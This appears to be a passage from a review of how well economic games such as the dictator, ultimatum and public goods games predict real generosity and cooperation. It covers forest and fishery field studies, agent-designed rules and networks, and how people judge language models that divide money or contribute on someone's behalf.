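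Wang and Navarro-Martinez then tried to improve the prediction by making a game more like the behaviour it was meant to predict. Participants played a dictator game with €5 to divide. A few days later, they walked across a university square with €15 they had just received, and a woman with a collection bucket asked them to give to a charity. Some weeks later, they received an email about volunteering. In each of three experiments, about 100 people played the game and returned for the later session. The first experiment used two versions of the game.

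| Version of the dictator game | Correlation with donations in the square | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Another student receives the money | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| A charity receives it | about 0.18 | 0.14 |
| A charity receives it, and the player has earned it | about 0.58 | −0.04 |
| The same, with a collector asking in person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

Most of the improvement came when players had to earn the money by typing sequences of letters and numbers. Players who gave nothing in the square had given a charity an average of €1.96 of the €5 they received for free, so what people give from the experimenter's money is weak evidence of how generous they are with their own.

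The final version predicts donations well partly because it is nearly identical to the field situation. Someone with a bucket asks for a charity donation from a person who has just been paid, and a few days later someone else with a bucket asks again. The result shows that people behave consistently when the situation hardly changes. The more realistic versions predicted interest in volunteering no better than the plain one did, so the added realism does not make the game a better measure of generosity in general.

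The two field behaviours did not predict each other either. Among 366 people, the correlation between donating in the square and showing interest in volunteering was 0.02. The games have a poor record of predicting generosity outside the laboratory, but a single generous act there may be no better at predicting another. A fairer test would compare play with an average of many acts by the same person, as researchers do with school grades and personality.

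It is also unclear which behaviour the games should predict. A game's defenders can say it was never meant to predict the behaviour it missed, and can think of an analogy afterwards for the behaviour it did predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, tried to settle this in advance by collecting the field settings that researchers link to the games. Of the 52 suitable papers they found in five leading economics journals, 34 named at least one such setting.

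Nine papers on public goods games named a setting. The most common were the design of pay and penalties and the behaviour of teams, with three papers each, and only one paper mentioned environmental policy. Of the five papers on ultimatum games that named a setting, two mentioned labour relations and one mentioned negotiations. These numbers are too small to rank the settings, but a wider search of journals and a survey of experimental economists found similar settings. Researchers could choose a setting from this list before collecting data, which would make a failed prediction harder to explain away.

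### Forests and fisheries

The games have predicted behaviour better among people who depend on a shared resource. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that manage forests in common. They used an experiment to count the conditional cooperators in each group, asked members how much effort they put into monitoring, and measured the state of the forest. Groups with more conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully, and monitoring was one of the main ways conditional cooperators enforced cooperation.

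This design has two advantages over the study in London. The experiment measured how people responded to others' contributions, which is what matters when neighbours share a forest, and the researchers compared whole groups. One member's odd answer affects a group's average much less than it affects a comparison between individuals. The result also fits the laboratory evidence that a few free-riders can undermine a group unless others pay to restrain them.

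However, the direction of causation is uncertain. People in a group with a healthy forest have seen their neighbours keep to the rules, and may contribute conditionally in an experiment because they have learned that others usually do their part. In *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, Rustagi later found that groups had the best forests only when they had both formal rules on forest use and cooperative values. He reports that this holds after accounting for how the groups formed and for earlier differences between them. If so, counting the conditional cooperators in a group is not enough to predict how well it will look after its forest.

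Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011), in *A Field Study on Cooperativeness and Impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons*, found a similar link among individual fishermen. Those who cooperated more in a public goods experiment exploited their shared fishing grounds less, as did those who were more patient in a separate task. Patience should matter in a fishery, where a catch today reduces later catches, but not in a public goods game where no resource carries over to later rounds. A single contribution in such a game therefore measures at most part of what sustains a fishery.

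These results are among the more favourable. Of the 26 earlier studies that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez sort by outcome, seven found significant correlations between a game and field behaviour, five found none and 14 had mixed results. Most of the 26 compared one game with one kind of behaviour, which makes it easier for chance findings to enter the literature.

Stoop, Noussair and van Soest (2012), in *From the Lab to the Field: Cooperation among Fishermen*, tested the dilemma at a fishing pond. Recreational fishermen there earned more as a group if each caught fewer fish, but they did not fish less. Further experiments ruled out the kind of people and the laboratory setting as explanations, which left the activity itself. A player who cooperates in a points game gives up only points, but a fisherman also gives up the pleasure of fishing. The payoffs in such an experiment may define a dilemma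 but omit something that the players value.

The pond experiment compared levels of cooperation in two settings. As Wang and Navarro-Martinez point out, the same people did not take part in both, so it did not test whether someone who contributes a lot in the laboratory also catches fewer fish. Its result is therefore compatible with Fehr and Leibbrandt's. People could cooperate much less when fishing than in the laboratory, and those who cooperate most in one setting could still cooperate most in the other.

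Another difference is what people have to agree on. *Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024) cites research on long-lasting fisheries, where the rules mostly state where, when and how people may fish, not how much they may catch. In the Public Goods Game, players can choose only how much to contribute, so the game leaves out solutions such as giving each family in a village its own stretch of water.

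### Trained rules and agents, tested on people

Hertz and colleagues recommend simulated environments such as Cleanup partly because people and learning agents can play in the same one. Researchers can train agents to predict how people will behave, then use data from people to improve the agents, for instance by changing the agents' rewards. Two experiments used learning agents to improve the rules or structure of a game for human players.

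Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a program to decide how to divide a public fund among players. The players started with unequal amounts of money and chose how much to put into the fund, and a rule determined what each got back. People who had played under both the program's rule and one designed by humans then voted on which to use, and the program's rule won a majority. It reduced the initial inequality and gave less to free-riders.

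This is hard because a rule that removes the dilemma can leave inequality in place. Suppose one player in the running example has 20 points, the other three have 5 each, and the fund still multiplies contributions by 1.6. If everyone gets back 1.6 times their own contribution, contributing is profitable and the dilemma disappears. But when they all contribute everything, the rich player ends with 32 points and the others with 8 each.

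Now suppose the rule rewards each player for the proportion of their own money they put in. If all four contribute everything, they share 56 points equally and get 14 each. The three poorer players would much prefer this, and they have a majority. But the rich player can keep 20 points by contributing nothing, so a selfish one will withdraw, and the others then get 8 each as before. A rule that shares more equally has to give the rich player a reason to take part, and the best compromise depends on how real people respond.

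Because people played under both rules, the vote is direct evidence that they preferred the trained rule in this game. It is weaker evidence that the rule is fair, since a majority can vote for a rule that exploits a minority. The result also depends on the players being unable to leave the game, hide their money or influence how the program was trained. People can do such things when a real government changes its taxes.

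McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained an agent to change a group's network instead of its payoffs. People played a cooperation game with the neighbours they were linked to, and the agent recommended which links to make or break. Groups with the agent cooperated much more than groups whose links never changed. The agent learned to place free-riders in small, highly cooperative neighbourhoods instead of isolating them. This gives a free-rider cooperative partners to respond to while limiting how many people the free-rider can discourage.

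The comparison supports a causal claim about this task, because the researchers decided which groups had the agent's help. It does not show that the same agent would work in another game, or in an office where people choose their colleagues for reasons other than cooperation. The agent also learned to recommend links rather than to make contributions, so its success is not evidence about how learning agents play the game.

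### Offers from a machine

When a program plays for someone, the result also depends on how other people respond to it. In 2003, Sanfey and colleagues found that people in the Ultimatum Game objected more to low offers from humans than from computers, and suggested that a computer's offer is less insulting because no intention lies behind it. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) describes two more recent experiments that suggest the opposite. Dvorak and colleagues (2025) found that responders raised their acceptance thresholds when a language model made the offer. Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people were more likely to reject low offers from an AI system than from a human, and less likely to reject high ones.

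Niszczota and Antoniou asked whether people apply different norms to language models. Their participants rated how socially appropriate each possible choice in the games was, without playing the games themselves. They could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating among the other participants, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others approved of, even if they privately disagreed. The researchers converted the four possible ratings to a scale from −1 to 1.

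In the first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated every way of dividing £10 in the dictator game. Half read that a person had made the choice, and half that a person had delegated it to a language model. Both groups considered an equal split the most appropriate, but the group that read about the model gave lower ratings to every gift from £0 to £7. The gap was about 0.2 for gifts of £4 and £5, equivalent to three in ten people choosing the next rating down.

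Stinginess cannot explain the lower rating for an equal split. Some participants may have disapproved of delegating such a decision. That would explain lower ratings for every gift, but not why the gap was smaller for gifts above half.

In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it was to reject each possible offer in the Ultimatum Game. The table shows how the ratings changed when a language model replaced one of the two human players.

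| Offer to the responder, out of £10 | A model makes the offer | A model rejects the offer |
|---|---|---|
| £0 to £5 | No significant change | No significant change |
| £6 to £10 | Rejection rated 0.12 to 0.17 more appropriate | No significant change |

Niszczota and Antoniou expected people to find it more appropriate to reject a model's low offers than a person's, as responders in the 2025 experiments seemed to. They found this difference only for generous offers, for which Borthakur and colleagues had found fewer rejections. Niszczota and Antoniou interpret their result to mean that people think a model should not be too generous with the money of the person it represents.

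The game's payoffs do not fit this explanation well, because refusing the offer does not protect the model's owner. If a model offers £8, its owner keeps £2, and a rejection takes that away too. Participants may have wanted to show disapproval of the model's choice, or may have suspected a mistake. The ratings cannot distinguish these possibilities, because nobody received such an offer or had to give up £8 to refuse it.

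The researchers also conclude that people do not object when a model rejects offers on someone's behalf. This is plausible, but the data do not rule out a small objection. Rejections of offers of £0 and £2 were rated about 0.1 less appropriate when a model made them, and both differences were significant before a correction for testing 11 offers at once, but not after it.

Even a clear norm does not determine what people will do. Niszczota and Antoniou mention research on driverless cars in which people agreed that a car should sacrifice its passenger to save more people, but did not want to own such a car. Someone might likewise say that a model should split money equally and still tell their own model to offer less.

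### Delegating a contribution

Huynh and colleagues cite an experiment with the collective-risk dilemma, a type of public goods game, in which people who delegated their contributions to artificial agents reached the target more often than people who played for themselves.

One possible reason is that delegation works as a commitment. When six players aim for exactly 120 units over ten rounds, a single missed contribution at the end makes the group fail. A person may be tempted to hold back in the last round, or may suspect that someone else will. An agent follows its instructions to the end, provided its owner cannot change them partway through. If this explanation is right, the benefit comes from fixing the plan in advance, and people might do equally well with binding written instructions and no artificial agent.

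Other research suggests that the benefit may shrink when only some players delegate. Huynh and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which adaptive players compensate for the efforts of artificial agents. If three agents in a group of six reliably contribute 4 units per round, they reach the target on their own, and the other three players can keep everything.

The owners' choice of agent matters too. Two players in the same group face the same risk, so whichever contributes less has the higher expected payoff, unless a failed group is certain to lose everything. An owner who compares his agent with the others in its group will therefore tend to switch to the one that contributes least. Huynh and colleagues simulated this kind of switching among the language models they had tested. When the population was a single group of six, the model that contributed least took over and groups reached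 the target less often. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, a model that contributed exactly its equal share did best when the risk was moderate or high, because agents that contributed too little often caused their own groups to fail.

The simulation used payoffs from real games between models, but no real owners. People might choose an agent by its price, its brand or its reputation for fairness instead of its earnings. To find out, researchers could let people choose between agents over many games. Some would see only their own group's results, and others would see the average across all groups. If the simulation is right, people who see only their own group's results will move towards agents that free-ride, even though agents that pay their share would earn them more.
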